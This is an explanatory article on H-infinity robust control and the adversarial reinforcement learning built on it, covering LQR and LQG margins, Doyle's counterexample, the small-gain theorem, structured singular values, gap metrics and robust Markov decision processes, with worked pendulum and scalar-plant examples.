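# H-infinity control and the robust reinforcement learning built on it

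## Why control engineers began designing for the worst case

H-infinity control is a method for designing feedback controllers, the devices and programs that measure what a system such as an aircraft, chemical plant or robot is doing and correct it. An H-infinity controller is designed to keep errors small under the most damaging disturbance of a given energy, whereas older methods minimise the average error under random noise. Control theorists developed the method between the late 1970s and 1989, and found that the design problem can also be treated as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the disturbance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, later used this game to train controllers that keep working when the real system differs from the simulator.

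### The feedback loop in two vocabularies

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines its future behaviour. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular speed. Sensors on the plant produce measurements, y, which the controller uses to compute a control input, u, that is fed back to the plant. A disturbance, w, is any input that the controller does not choose, and the term also covers the effect of errors in the engineer's model of the plant. A controller is stabilising if the state returns to rest when there is no disturbance. There are usually many stabilising controllers, and a cost function ranks them by penalising both state deviations and control effort.

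In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a policy, and reward is cost with the sign reversed. The value function gives the total reward that follows from each state. In actor-critic methods, one part of the program, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value function. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward k steps ahead by λ to the power k, with a discount factor λ a little below one, while the classical control problem has no discount. Suppose the state grows by 2 per cent at each step and the cost is its square. The cost per step then grows by a factor of 1.0404, so the undiscounted sum is infinite. With λ = 0.95, each discounted term is about 0.988 times the previous one, so the discounted sum is finite. A finite discounted cost therefore does not prove that a controller is stabilising,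 but a finite undiscounted cost does, as long as every motion that can grow adds to the cost.

### What the linear-quadratic regulator guarantees

The standard optimal controller of the 1960s was the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It assumes a linear plant, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, perfect measurement of the whole state, and a cost equal to the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight state deviation and control effort. The optimal control is u = −Kx, where the fixed gain matrix K comes from solving a quadratic matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

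Nothing in that cost mentions errors in the model, yet LQR tolerates a good deal of them. Engineers express the tolerance as margins: how far a named change in the loop can go before stability is lost. The gain margin concerns an actuator that delivers m times the commanded input instead of exactly the commanded input. The phase margin concerns a lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the model omits. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a page of lecture notes, derives both from an identity that Rudolf Kalman found. Let L(jω) be the complex number by which a sine wave of frequency ω changes on one trip round the loop. Feedback subtracts, so a wave that comes back as −1 times itself keeps itself going, and that is the edge of instability. For an LQR loop with one input, Kalman's identity implies

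|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

which means that L never comes within distance 1 of the point −1.

The margins follow from L staying at least a distance of 1 from −1 at every frequency. A loop that is stable at m = 1 can become unstable only if mL reaches −1 at some frequency, that is, if L = −1/m. This point is |1 − 1/m| from −1, which is less than 1 for every m above one half, so L cannot reach it. The loop therefore stays stable for any actuator gain above half the nominal value, with no upper limit. A phase shift of φ moves the critical point along the unit circle to a distance of 2 sin(φ/2) from −1. This distance is less than 1 for φ below 60 degrees, so the loop also tolerates any phase shift smaller than that.

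The guarantee holds only if Q and R have positive eigenvalues and the cost contains no product of state and input, according to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*. Several researchers share credit for it. LTH's *History of Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund, traces the margins to Kalman in 1964. For plants with several inputs, Safonov and Fan's 1997 *Editorial* to a journal issue on stability margins credits P. K. Wong, whose 1975 master's thesis proved that the system stays stable even if the gains of all input channels are halved, or raised by any amount, at the same time. Safonov and Michael Athans added the 60-degree phase margin in 1976.

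### What a state estimator takes away

Few plants have a sensor for every state, so engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter. The filter simulates a model of the plant and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Feeding the estimate into the LQR gains gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. If the noise is Gaussian with known statistics, no other controller has a lower average cost, and the engineer can design the filter and the regulator separately.

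By 1975 this theory had run into trouble in practice. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas, and an equally disappointing design for the F-8C Crusader aircraft. Their *Editorial* describes the period from the perspective of MIT, where Safonov was for much of it. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had already complained in 1971 that LQG theory ignored the need for adequate margins when loop gains change. Nobody had settled whether LQG carried some weaker guarantee of its own until John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, wrote a two-page note, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978). Its whole abstract reads "There are none," meaning that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

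His plant has two states, both of which grow exponentially if left alone:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is random process noise of intensity σ, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The regulator applies u = −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). When q = σ = 60, both gains equal 10.

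Now let the actuator deliver mu while the filter goes on computing with u. Plant and filter together have four states, and the loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Just two coefficients depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

With both gains at 10, the first is 16 + 200(m − 1), which is positive only for m above 0.92. The second is 1 + 100(1 − m), which is positive only for m below 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full Routh–Hurwitz test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator 1 per cent stronger than its data sheet therefore brings this optimal loop to the edge of instability. If the engineer could measure both states and kept the regulator gain at 10, the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2.

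The product df, the filter's gain times the regulator's gain, causes the failure. When the actuator delivers slightly more than the filter assumes, the estimate moves away from the true state, and the equations multiply the actuator error by df. At gains of 100, the necessary conditions for stability allow the actuator to deliver only between 0.990 and 1.0001 times what the filter assumes, and this range shrinks to nothing as the weights grow. Doyle noted the irony that designers of the day hoped to make a loop less sensitive by penalising control effort lightly or assuming large process noise, but in his example these rules of thumb destroy the margin. He also wrote that stable plants can fail in the same way, though his note gives no example. He advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as classical designers always had.

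### Whether sensible weights avoid the problem

Choosing different weights would not solve the problem in Doyle's example. Since q and σ are positive, f and d both exceed 4, so the upper limit on m, which is 1 + 1/(df), is always below 1.0625. This leaves an upward margin of less than 6.25 per cent, which is far too small for most real actuators.

A different noise model does help. In Doyle's version, a single noise source drives both states. Suppose instead that the noise enters only through the second state, as the control input does. The table gives the margins for q = 1.

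| Design | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase lag tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° |

Moving the noise to a more ordinary place does almost nothing to restore the margins by itself. They return only when the designer also deliberately specifies far more noise than there is. At σ = 10¹², the filter has gains of about 1,400 and one million, so it passes real sensor noise almost unfiltered into the control input. Doyle had hinted at such fictitious noise at the end of his note. The technique grew into loop transfer recovery, part of the considerable body of 1980s research that *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem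 with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO control systems* (Mahinzaeim and Mehran, 2025) traces back to the counterexample.

Sigurd Skogestad, co-author of a standard textbook on multivariable control, had to address the question of fair tuning more directly. His book applies LQG to a plant that initially responds in the wrong direction, and LQG does badly. Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala objected that better weights give a good response. In *You are not fair with LQG!*, a note on the book's website, Skogestad at first agreed, writing that a good engineer can probably make any method work for a plant with one input and one output. He withdrew the concession in May 2005. Lindberg's design handled changes of target better, but its feedback part was identical to the one in the book, so it rejected disturbances just as poorly and was no more robust. The episode shows that even specialists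 can easily mistake a good-looking simulation for evidence of robustness. The table shows that LQG does not always fail, but engineers cannot tell from its cost function when it does.

A large phase margin can also be misleading, because the loop may still tolerate only a short delay. In Doyle's plant with both states measured, a regulator gain of 10 tolerates a phase lag of 78 degrees, which at the crossover frequency is a delay of 0.14 time units. A gain of 100 tolerates 89 degrees but a delay of only 0.016, because the loop reacts about ten times faster. Neither of the two LQR guarantees ensures that the loop can tolerate any minimum delay.

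### From average noise to the worst disturbance

Loop transfer recovery repairs an average-case design after the fact, but another group of theorists changed the design criterion itself. J. Medanić's 1967 paper *Bounds on performance index and the Riccati equation in differential games* linked the Riccati equation to two-player games. Safonov and Fan call his work remarkably prescient for applying games to controllers that tolerate uncertainty. E. F. Mageirou and Y. C. Ho built on it in 1977, but their theory went largely unnoticed until others rediscovered it ten years later as the game approach to H-infinity control.

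George Zames of McGill University made the change that gave the field its name. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), he made two complaints about the average-case tradition. One was that LQG and its relatives require the power spectrum of the disturbance, its strength at each frequency, when the designer often knows only a set to which it belongs. In his example from audio engineering, the signal is usually one of many narrow bands somewhere between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, and a single wide-band noise across the whole range describes it poorly.

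The other complaint was mathematical, and Zames gave it more weight. A feedback loop multiplies the responses of its parts, and the average size of a product can exceed the product of the average sizes. Take a component with response 0.141/(s + 0.01), where s stands for jω. Its size is 1 by the average measure defined below, but two of them in series have size 10. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller constant, and adjusting the numerator to keep each component at size 1, can make the size of the pair arbitrarily large. If instead the size of a component is the largest factor by which it can amplify any input, the size of a series connection never exceeds the product of the sizes. An engineer can then bound the effect of an unknown part of the plant from its size alone. The small-gain theorem, a basic test for stability, relies on the same property.

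The largest amplification is the H-infinity norm. Let w be the disturbance and z the error signal, the collection of quantities that the design must keep small, and let the energy of a signal be the integral of its square over time. Then, for a stable loop G that turns w into z,

‖G‖∞² = the largest possible value of (energy of z) / (energy of w),

over all disturbances of finite energy. The norm itself is the square root of this ratio, so a design that holds the norm below a chosen attenuation level γ holds the energy ratio below γ². The second definition looks at frequencies:

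‖G‖∞ = the peak of |G(jω)| over all ω.

With several inputs and outputs, the largest singular value of the matrix G(jω) takes the place of the absolute value. The two definitions agree because a linear system changes only the size and phase of a sine wave. Every signal of finite energy is a mixture of sine waves, no mixture can come out amplified more than its most amplified component, and a long enough burst near the peak frequency comes as close to the peak as one wishes. (The H stands for Hardy space, a class of functions to which the frequency responses of stable systems belong, and the infinity sign marks the maximum.)

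The average-case measure is the H2 norm. Its square is the integral of |G(jω)|² over all frequencies, divided by 2π, and it equals the mean power of z when w is white noise of unit intensity. LQG minimises exactly this. The two norms can rank the same pair of loops differently:

- Loop A has response 1/(s + 1). Its squared H2 norm is 1/2, and its H-infinity norm is 1.
- Loop B has response 4/(s + 16). Its squared H2 norm is 16/32, again 1/2, and its H-infinity norm is 4/16, or 0.25.

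The loops perform equally well on average under white noise, because B lets through a sixteenth of A's power at low frequencies but over a band sixteen times as wide. However, a slow, steady push moves the error four times as far in A as in B. The energy ratio also shows A's sensitivity to slow disturbances. For a disturbance that decays as e^(−εt), A's ratio is exactly 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.5 for ε = 1, 0.91 for ε = 0.1 and 0.99 for ε = 0.01. The ratio approaches its worst-case value of 1 as ε approaches zero, but no single disturbance attains it.

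Loop A has a smaller error than loop B against disturbances faster than 4 radians per unit of time, so B is not better in every respect. Zames wrote that minimising the largest amplification amounts to a minimax solution, and he cautioned that minimax methods do not necessarily describe uncertainty more faithfully than averages do. He argued for them because they handle products. Later accounts that present worst-case design as simply the more realistic choice go further than he did.

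Zames also showed that the unweighted norm is useless as a target. No physical plant responds to infinitely fast inputs, so at very high frequencies feedback does nothing and the disturbance reaches the output undiminished. The peak of the sensitivity, the response from a disturbance at the output to the output itself, can therefore never fall below 1. Zames's solution was to have the designer choose a weight that makes some frequencies count more than others. *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (Zames and Francis, 1983) used such a weighted norm to measure both the effect of disturbances and the tolerance of changes in the plant. LQG also uses weights, but they express how heavily errors are penalized and the statistics of the noise, whereas H-infinity weights express the frequencies at which the designer expects problems.

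By 1984 theorists had a procedure for the general H∞ problem, but it was hard for engineers to use because it required several Riccati equations of growing size and produced controllers with very many internal states. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, replaced it with two Riccati equations and a controller with no more states than the plant and its weights combined. They compared their solution with the LQG solution step by step and interpreted the problem as a game in which one player picks the disturbance w to increase the error and the other picks the control input u to reduce it.

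H-infinity control still differed from LQG in two ways. First, the H2 norm of a given loop takes a fixed number of operations to compute, while the H-infinity norm requires a search that guesses γ, tests whether the norm is below it, and adjusts the guess. Second, a controller that meets the chosen γ may not exist, because some plants do not allow that much attenuation. Doyle and colleagues note that as γ goes to infinity, their main controller becomes the H2 controller, whose margins Doyle had shown in 1978 to have no lower limit.

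## Deciding what the disturbance stands for

An H-infinity norm means little until the engineer has decided what the disturbance and the error signal are. The disturbance can stand for wind gusts, sensor noise, or the difference between the real plant and the model, and a controller that copes with one may fail under another. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer likewise has to decide what the adversary, the player who picks the disturbance, may change.

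### The generalised plant and its weights

Control engineers start with a single block, the generalised plant. The disturbance w and the control input u go into it, and the error signal z and the measurements y come out. Connecting the controller from y back to u leaves a closed loop from w to z, and the controller must keep the norm of that loop small. The block contains the physical plant and weights, which are filters the engineer attaches to w and z.

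Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper that brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning, used an inverted pendulum whose equation is short enough to show the whole procedure:

ml²θ̈ = −bθ̇ + mgl sin θ + u

Here θ is the angle from upright, u the torque at the pivot, m = 1 kg the mass, l = 1 m the length, b = 0.01 the friction and g = 9.8 m/s² the acceleration of gravity. To account for gusts, an engineer adds a torque w to the right-hand side and puts the angle and the control torque into z, each multiplied by a weight that sets its importance. If the gusts are slow, w can pass through a low-pass filter before it reaches the pendulum, so that the opponent achieves little by putting energy into fast changes. Adding the filter's state to the plant's state makes the design equations larger but doesn't change their form.

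The weight on model error should usually rise with frequency. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* notes that a nominal model is commonly accurate at low frequencies but is less accurate at high ones, where parasitic and nonlinear effects become significant.

Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, breaks the work into three steps: describe the set of plants the real one might be, check that the loop is stable for all of them, and check that it performs well for all of them. The second and third steps are mostly mathematical. The first depends on knowing how somebody built the model and what they left out, and models seldom come with that information. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, complained that "there is no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory."

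### Model error as a disturbance

To handle model error, engineers "pull out" the uncertainty, as Johansson puts it in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*. They write the real plant as the model plus an unknown block Δ, which takes the error signal z and returns a disturbance w. They assume a limit on the norm of Δ. Signals now travel in a loop, from w through the designed system to z, and from z through Δ back to w.

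The small-gain theorem gives the condition under which that loop is safe. If the designed system is stable and its norm from w to z is at most γ, the combined loop is stable for every stable Δ with a norm below 1/γ. The argument takes two lines. Add an outside disturbance d to the output of Δ, and write ‖·‖ for the square root of a signal's energy. Then

‖z‖ ≤ γ(‖Δ‖‖z‖ + ‖d‖), so ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ / (1 − γ‖Δ‖).

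If γ‖Δ‖ is below 1, a finite d produces a finite z, because every trip round the loop shrinks the signal. (A full proof first applies the inequality up to a finite time, because the inequality can be rearranged only if ‖z‖ is finite.) The argument holds for signals of any shape or timing. A controller that responds weakly to every disturbance therefore also tolerates model error, and halving γ doubles the size of error it tolerates. For linear systems the converse also holds, since some stable Δ of size 1/‖G‖∞, where G is the designed loop from w to z, brings the loop to the edge of instability.

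Random noise is a poor model of the disturbance caused by modelling errors. Morimoto and Doya point out that this disturbance can be strongly correlated, so the usual Gaussian assumption may not hold. One hundred independent pushes of size 1 in random directions typically add up to about 10, whereas one hundred in the same direction add up to 100.

### A pendulum three times as heavy

Morimoto and Doya trained controllers on the pendulum above and then tested them with a mass of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, which their robust controller handled and a standard one did not. Dividing each equation by its own ml² shows what had changed:

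Model: θ̈ = −0.01θ̇ + 9.8 sin θ + u

Test: θ̈ = −0.1θ̇ + 9.8 sin θ + u/3

The gravity terms are identical, because the heavier mass has proportionally more inertia. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the disturbance that would turn the model into the test pendulum:

w = −0.09θ̇ − (2/3)u

At an angular speed of 2 radians per second and a torque of 3 newton-metres, the friction part of w is 0.18 and the torque part is 2, so the "heavier pendulum" behaves mainly like one whose motor has lost two thirds of its strength.

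The small-gain theorem can now be checked against a direct calculation. Ignore friction, stay near the upright position where sin θ ≈ θ, and let the controller be u = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇. The error signal is the torque u, and Δ multiplies it by −2/3. Under a constant w the pendulum settles at θ = w/(k₁ − 9.8), where the controller applies a torque of size k₁/(k₁ − 9.8) times w. At zero frequency the small-gain condition is therefore

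(2/3) × k₁/(k₁ − 9.8) < 1, which means k₁ > 29.4.

The direct method uses the equation of the heavier pendulum under the same controller, θ̈ + (k₂/3)θ̇ + (k₁/3 − 9.8)θ = 0. The pendulum is stable exactly when both coefficients are positive, so k₁ must again exceed 29.4, but k₂ only has to exceed zero.

The two calculations give different results away from zero frequency. With k₁ = 40 and k₂ = 5, the heavier pendulum is stable, but the response of the torque to w peaks at 1.87 near 4.6 radians per second. The theorem therefore covers errors only up to 1/1.87, or 0.54, which is less than two thirds. It has to allow for every error of a given size, including errors that shift the phase. An actuator that delivers two thirds of the commanded torque at that frequency, with a lag of 30 degrees, is an error of size 0.54, and it does bring this loop to the edge of instability. Passing the test for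 errors of two thirds would take a k₂ above 7.6. If the engineer is certain that only the mass is in doubt, the extra gain is conservatism, meaning performance given up to guard against cases that cannot occur. Few engineers are likely to be that certain, but they have to make this judgment themselves because calculating the norm does not settle it.

A bound on the error caused by delay should vary with frequency. If the torque arrives τ seconds late, the relative error at frequency ω has size 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which never exceeds ωτ but reaches 2 at high frequencies. With a constant bound of 2, the theorem would require the torque to respond to w by a factor below one half at every frequency. No gains can meet this requirement, because the factor at zero frequency is k₁/(k₁ − 9.8), which is always above 1. A weight of ωτ works far better. In the loop with gains 40 and 5, ω times the response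 peaks at 9.82, so the theorem guarantees stability for delays up to 0.102 seconds, close to the exact limit of 0.105 seconds.

The same loop thus tolerates a tripled mass but fails when its motor responds 0.11 seconds late. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, the online summary of a chapter in Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, distinguishes parametric uncertainty, where the numbers in the model are wrong, from unmodelled dynamics, where the model omits part of the behaviour. Tests that vary mass and friction cover only parametric uncertainty. Lehtomaki made the same objection to designs based on parameter ranges, because no choice of parameters can reproduce omitted dynamics unless the model gains extra states.

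### Several errors at once

A real plant usually has several uncertain parts, and the engineer often knows which signals each part can affect. Stacking them into one block Δ and bounding only its norm throws that knowledge away. Suppose that at some frequency a loop has two disturbances and two error signals, with

z₁ = 10w₂ and z₂ = 0.1w₁.

The largest singular value is 10, so the small-gain theorem covers errors only up to 0.1. At that size, the destabilizing error is w₂ = 0.1z₁, a path from the first error signal to the second disturbance. Suppose this path is physically impossible because z₁ feeds only w₁, with gain δ₁, and z₂ feeds only w₂, with gain δ₂. One trip round the loop then multiplies a signal by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁δ₂, or δ₁δ₂, so the loop is safe as long as both errors are below 1, which is ten times the limit obtained without using this structure.

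The structured singular value, written μ, turns this reasoning into a number. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix M, here the response from w to z at one frequency, as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the permitted structure that makes I − MΔ singular),

or zero if no such Δ exists. Singularity means that a signal can keep itself going round the loop. In the example μ is 1, against a largest singular value of 10. If Δ may be any matrix at all, μ equals the largest singular value, and the structured test reduces to the ordinary one.

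Computing μ exactly is hard, so engineers use bounds. The upper bound comes from changing units. Measuring z₁ and w₁ in units ten times as large leaves δ₁ unchanged but turns the example into z₁ = w₂ and z₂ = w₁, whose largest singular value is 1. Packard and Doyle show that such rescalings never change μ, so the lowest they can bring the largest singular value is an upper bound on μ. Searching for that bound is a convex problem, with no misleading local minima.

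The same calculation can also check performance. By the converse of the small-gain theorem, the norm from an outside disturbance d to an error e is below 1 exactly when the system stays stable with any fictitious error block of size up to 1 connecting e back to d. The engineer adds this block to the real ones, and computing μ then checks both stability and performance for every plant in the set.

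Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder than checking one. Engineers mostly use DK-iteration, which alternates between finding the best controller for fixed scalings and the best scalings for a fixed controller. Each step is tractable when the model is known, but the alternation can stop before it reaches the best combination of controller and scalings. μ as defined here also doesn't help with the pendulum's mass. Its blocks are complex numbers, which can shift phase, and with a single such block μ is just the size of the response, which is still 1.87. Treating the mass as a real number requires a version of μ with mixed real and complex blocks, which Packard and Doyle list among the extensions of the theory.

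### When two models count as close

So far the size of an error has meant the norm of the difference between plant and model. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial, uses examples from Åström and Murray's textbook to show how badly that measure can mislead:

P₁ = 100/(s + 1)

P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P₃ = 100/(s − 1)

P₂ is P₁ with two fast lags added, such as a sluggish actuator might introduce. When the input steps from 0 to 1, the outputs of P₁ and P₂ are so similar that a little measurement noise would hide the difference. Without feedback, the output of P₃ grows without limit. But feeding the output back with a gain of 1 makes P₂ unstable, while P₁ and P₃ become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which are both stable and indistinguishable in practice. The H-infinity norm of the difference is 4.84 for P₁ and P₂ and infinite for P₁ and P₃, so it ranks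 the pairs the wrong way round for feedback.

Gap metrics measure the distance between plants as feedback sees it. The version due to Glenn Vinnicombe, the ν-gap, takes the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that the two plants pass a test on their unstable modes, and is 1 otherwise. The denominator discounts differences at frequencies where both plants have a large gain, because strong feedback suppresses them there. At zero frequency P₁ and P₃ equal 100 and −100, and the formula gives 200/10,001, or 0.02, which is their ν-gap. For P₁ and P₂ the ν-gap is 0.89, reached near 66 radians per unit of time, where the loop has little gain left and the lags have turned the phase.

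Each controller has a corresponding margin and stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the model is below it. For P₁ with a feedback gain of 1, the margin is 0.71. P₃ is well within that margin, but P₂ is outside it. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) extends the idea to other ways of describing uncertainty: the closer two plants are, the more margin is guaranteed to remain and the less the closed-loop performance can change. A less aggressive controller also helps. JuliaControl reports that a feedback gain of 0.2 stabilises P₂ with a phase margin of 47 degrees. Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends partly on how aggressive the controller will be, so matching recorded trajectories cannot settle the question.

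### What an adversary may touch

The 2022 survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, sorts methods by what the adversary can alter: external forces, the controller's actions, its observations, or the environment's transition probabilities. In the pendulum example, the same error is treated differently depending on which of these the adversary can alter.

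A force adversary, which adds a torque w, can reproduce the heavier pendulum exactly by applying −0.09θ̇ − (2/3)u. If w is limited to 1 newton-metre, it can do this only while the controller's torque u is less than about 1.5 newton-metres. To imitate a delay, the adversary would have to apply the difference between the earlier torque and the present one. This requires a memory of past torques and, when the command reverses, up to twice the motor's maximum torque.

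An action adversary replaces the controller's action u with the mixture (1 − α)u + αv, where the adversary chooses v and α sets its strength. With α = 1/3 and v = −u, the motor delivers u/3, as in the heavier pendulum. But the adversary can also apply a third of the motor's full torque when the controller's action is zero, which no change of mass can do. The error from a wrong mass fades as the pendulum comes to rest, while the adversary can keep pushing. Training against this adversary therefore prepares the controller for a different and harsher problem than a wrong mass.

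Observation adversaries distort what the controller perceives. The survey traces them to the discovery that small changes in the input can mislead neural networks. They are suited to modeling sensors that are biased or late. For example, when the pendulum turns at 2 radians per second, a sensor that lags by 0.1 seconds gets the angle wrong by about 0.2 radians. Such an adversary would have to report a third of the true angle and speed to imitate the heavier pendulum, and a tight limit on sensor error rules that out.

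### Robust Markov decision processes

The transition-based approach has the most developed theory. A Markov decision process describes an environment by the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces those probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set, and ranks policies by their worst expected return over the set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005.

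Most algorithms assume that the set is rectangular. In the strictest version, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains, the adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, whatever it picks elsewhere. The value of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′)[r + λV(s′)],

where a is the action, p ranges over the probabilities allowed for s and a, r is the reward and λ the discount factor. A program can solve this by repeated updating, much as it would without the adversary. Without rectangularity the updating breaks down, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

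A rectangular adversary, however, may combine errors that cannot occur together. Suppose a machine passes its first stage with probability p and its second with probability 1 − p, where p is one unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of passing both is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. A rectangular adversary may use p = 0.4 in the first stage and p = 0.6 in the second, which lowers the chance to 0.16. The same problem arises with the pendulum, because it has only one mass but a rectangular adversary may choose a new one in every state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) observes that shared parameters of this kind arise naturally in applications.

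*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recovers part of the missing structure with k-rectangular sets, in which the choices already revealed can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the remaining states. If the adversary may depart from the nominal model at most K times along a trajectory, k is K + 1, because only the number of departures already used affects what remains possible. When the adversary chooses is also part of the model. In *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the adversary chooses after seeing the state and action, and the paper notes that a single unknown model fixed at the outset need not define the same problem.

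Åström and Murray's plants show which modelling errors such sets can cover while staying small and which require a much larger set. Sampled every 0.01 units of time, P₁ sends its state x to 0.990x + 0.995u, and P₃ sends it to 1.010x + 1.005u. A fairly small set around each transition of P₁ therefore contains P₃, even though P₁ is stable and P₃ is not. P₂ has two additional states, from lags that the model P₁ omits. When the input steps from 0 to 1, the output of P₂ rises by about 0.02 in the first interval, compared with 0.995 for P₁. To contain P₂, the set would have to let the adversary cancel almost all of an action's effect. The designer could instead add recent actions or the lags themselves to the model's state, but would first have to suspect that the lags exist.

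### Counterparts to weights and structure

In robust reinforcement learning, the reward defines the error signal, so its coefficients serve as weights of a sort. In their swing-up task, Morimoto and Doya gave squared torque a weight of 0.04 and set γ to 0.22. Near the upright position, a controller that met the undiscounted H-infinity bound would keep 0.04 times the torque's energy below γ², or 0.0484, times the disturbance's energy. The gain from the disturbance w to the torque would then be at most 1.1, and the small-gain theorem would guarantee stability for a loss of up to 91 per cent of the motor's strength, well beyond the two thirds in their test. The learned controller doesn't have this guarantee because they discounted future rewards, but the calculation suggests that the weights suited the test. Their reward does not include angular speed, so the bound does not directly cover changes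 in friction.

Constant weights like these treat slow and fast errors alike. The survey's four categories distinguish which quantity the adversary alters, but not how fast it may alter it. A designer could put a filter between the adversary and the simulator and add the filter's state to what the controller observes, but choosing the filter takes the kind of knowledge about the plant that made the delay calculation above come out so close.

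The nearest counterpart to μ is in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021), which carries out DK-iteration without knowing the plant's equations. The controller step trains against an adversary with the scalings held fixed, and the scaling step changes the scalings slightly and measures how the norm changes. The method applies to linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, and it uses scalings that do not vary with frequency. *Model-Free μ-Synthesis* (2024) uses direct search to extend the approach to controllers that measure only some outputs, and reports better results than DK-iteration in some cases.

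With either method, the engineer must still first decide what the disturbance stands for. An ordinary simulator shows how the plant responds to outside disturbances, but the method of Keivan and colleagues requires a simulator with additional inputs and outputs where the unknown block would connect. To allow for unmodelled dynamics in the motor, the engineer has to modify the simulator at the motor's input so that it sends the commanded torque to the unknown block and adds the block's output to that torque.

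## Solving the worst-case design as a game when the model is known

Once the engineer has a model of the plant and has decided what w and z stand for, they can calculate the controller. For a linear plant whose whole state the controller can measure, the calculation reduces to one quadratic equation and one inequality.

A plant with a single state is enough to show every step. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used this one:

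x⁺ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

Here x⁺ is the state one time step later. Left alone, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 each step. The controller measures x and applies u = −Kx. Since u enters with a minus sign, K must be negative to push the state back towards zero. The error signal z contains x and u with equal weights, so its energy is the sum of x² + u² over all time steps.

### From an energy bound to a game

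The design requirement is that, starting from rest, the energy of z stays below γ² times the energy of w, whatever w is. Moving everything to one side gives

J = Σ (x² + u² − γ²w²) < 0 for every w other than zero.

The controller minimises J and the adversary maximises it, which makes this a zero-sum game. J penalises the adversary by γ² for each unit of energy it uses. Zhang and colleagues chose γ = 1.44, which gives a penalty of 2.0736 per unit.

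Suppose that when both players do their best from state x, the outcome is J = Px² for some number P. Write the plant as x⁺ = ax + bu + cw, with a = 2.7, b = −0.45 and c = −0.15. The outcome from x must equal the cost of the present step plus the outcome from the next state:

Px² = min over u, max over w, of x² + u² − γ²w² + P(ax + bu + cw)²

The adversary's choice comes first. Collecting the terms that involve w and completing the square turns −γ²w² + P(ax + bu + cw)² into

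−(γ² − c²P)(w − w*)² + S(ax + bu)²,

where w* = cP(ax + bu)/(γ² − c²P) and S = γ²P/(γ² − c²P).

As long as γ² exceeds c²P, the first term is never positive, so the adversary's best move is w = w*. Its presence raises the price of the next state from P to S. The controller then faces x² + u² + S(ax + bu)², an ordinary LQR step at this higher price, and a second completed square gives

(1 + b²S)(u + Kx)² + [1 + a²S/(1 + b²S)]x², with K = abS/(1 + b²S).

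The controller's best move is u = −Kx, which removes the first term. What remains must equal Px², and after some rearranging this is the Riccati equation of the game:

P = 1 + a² / (1/P + b² − c²/γ²)

Without the term c²/γ² it would be the LQR Riccati equation. The adversary changes nothing else.

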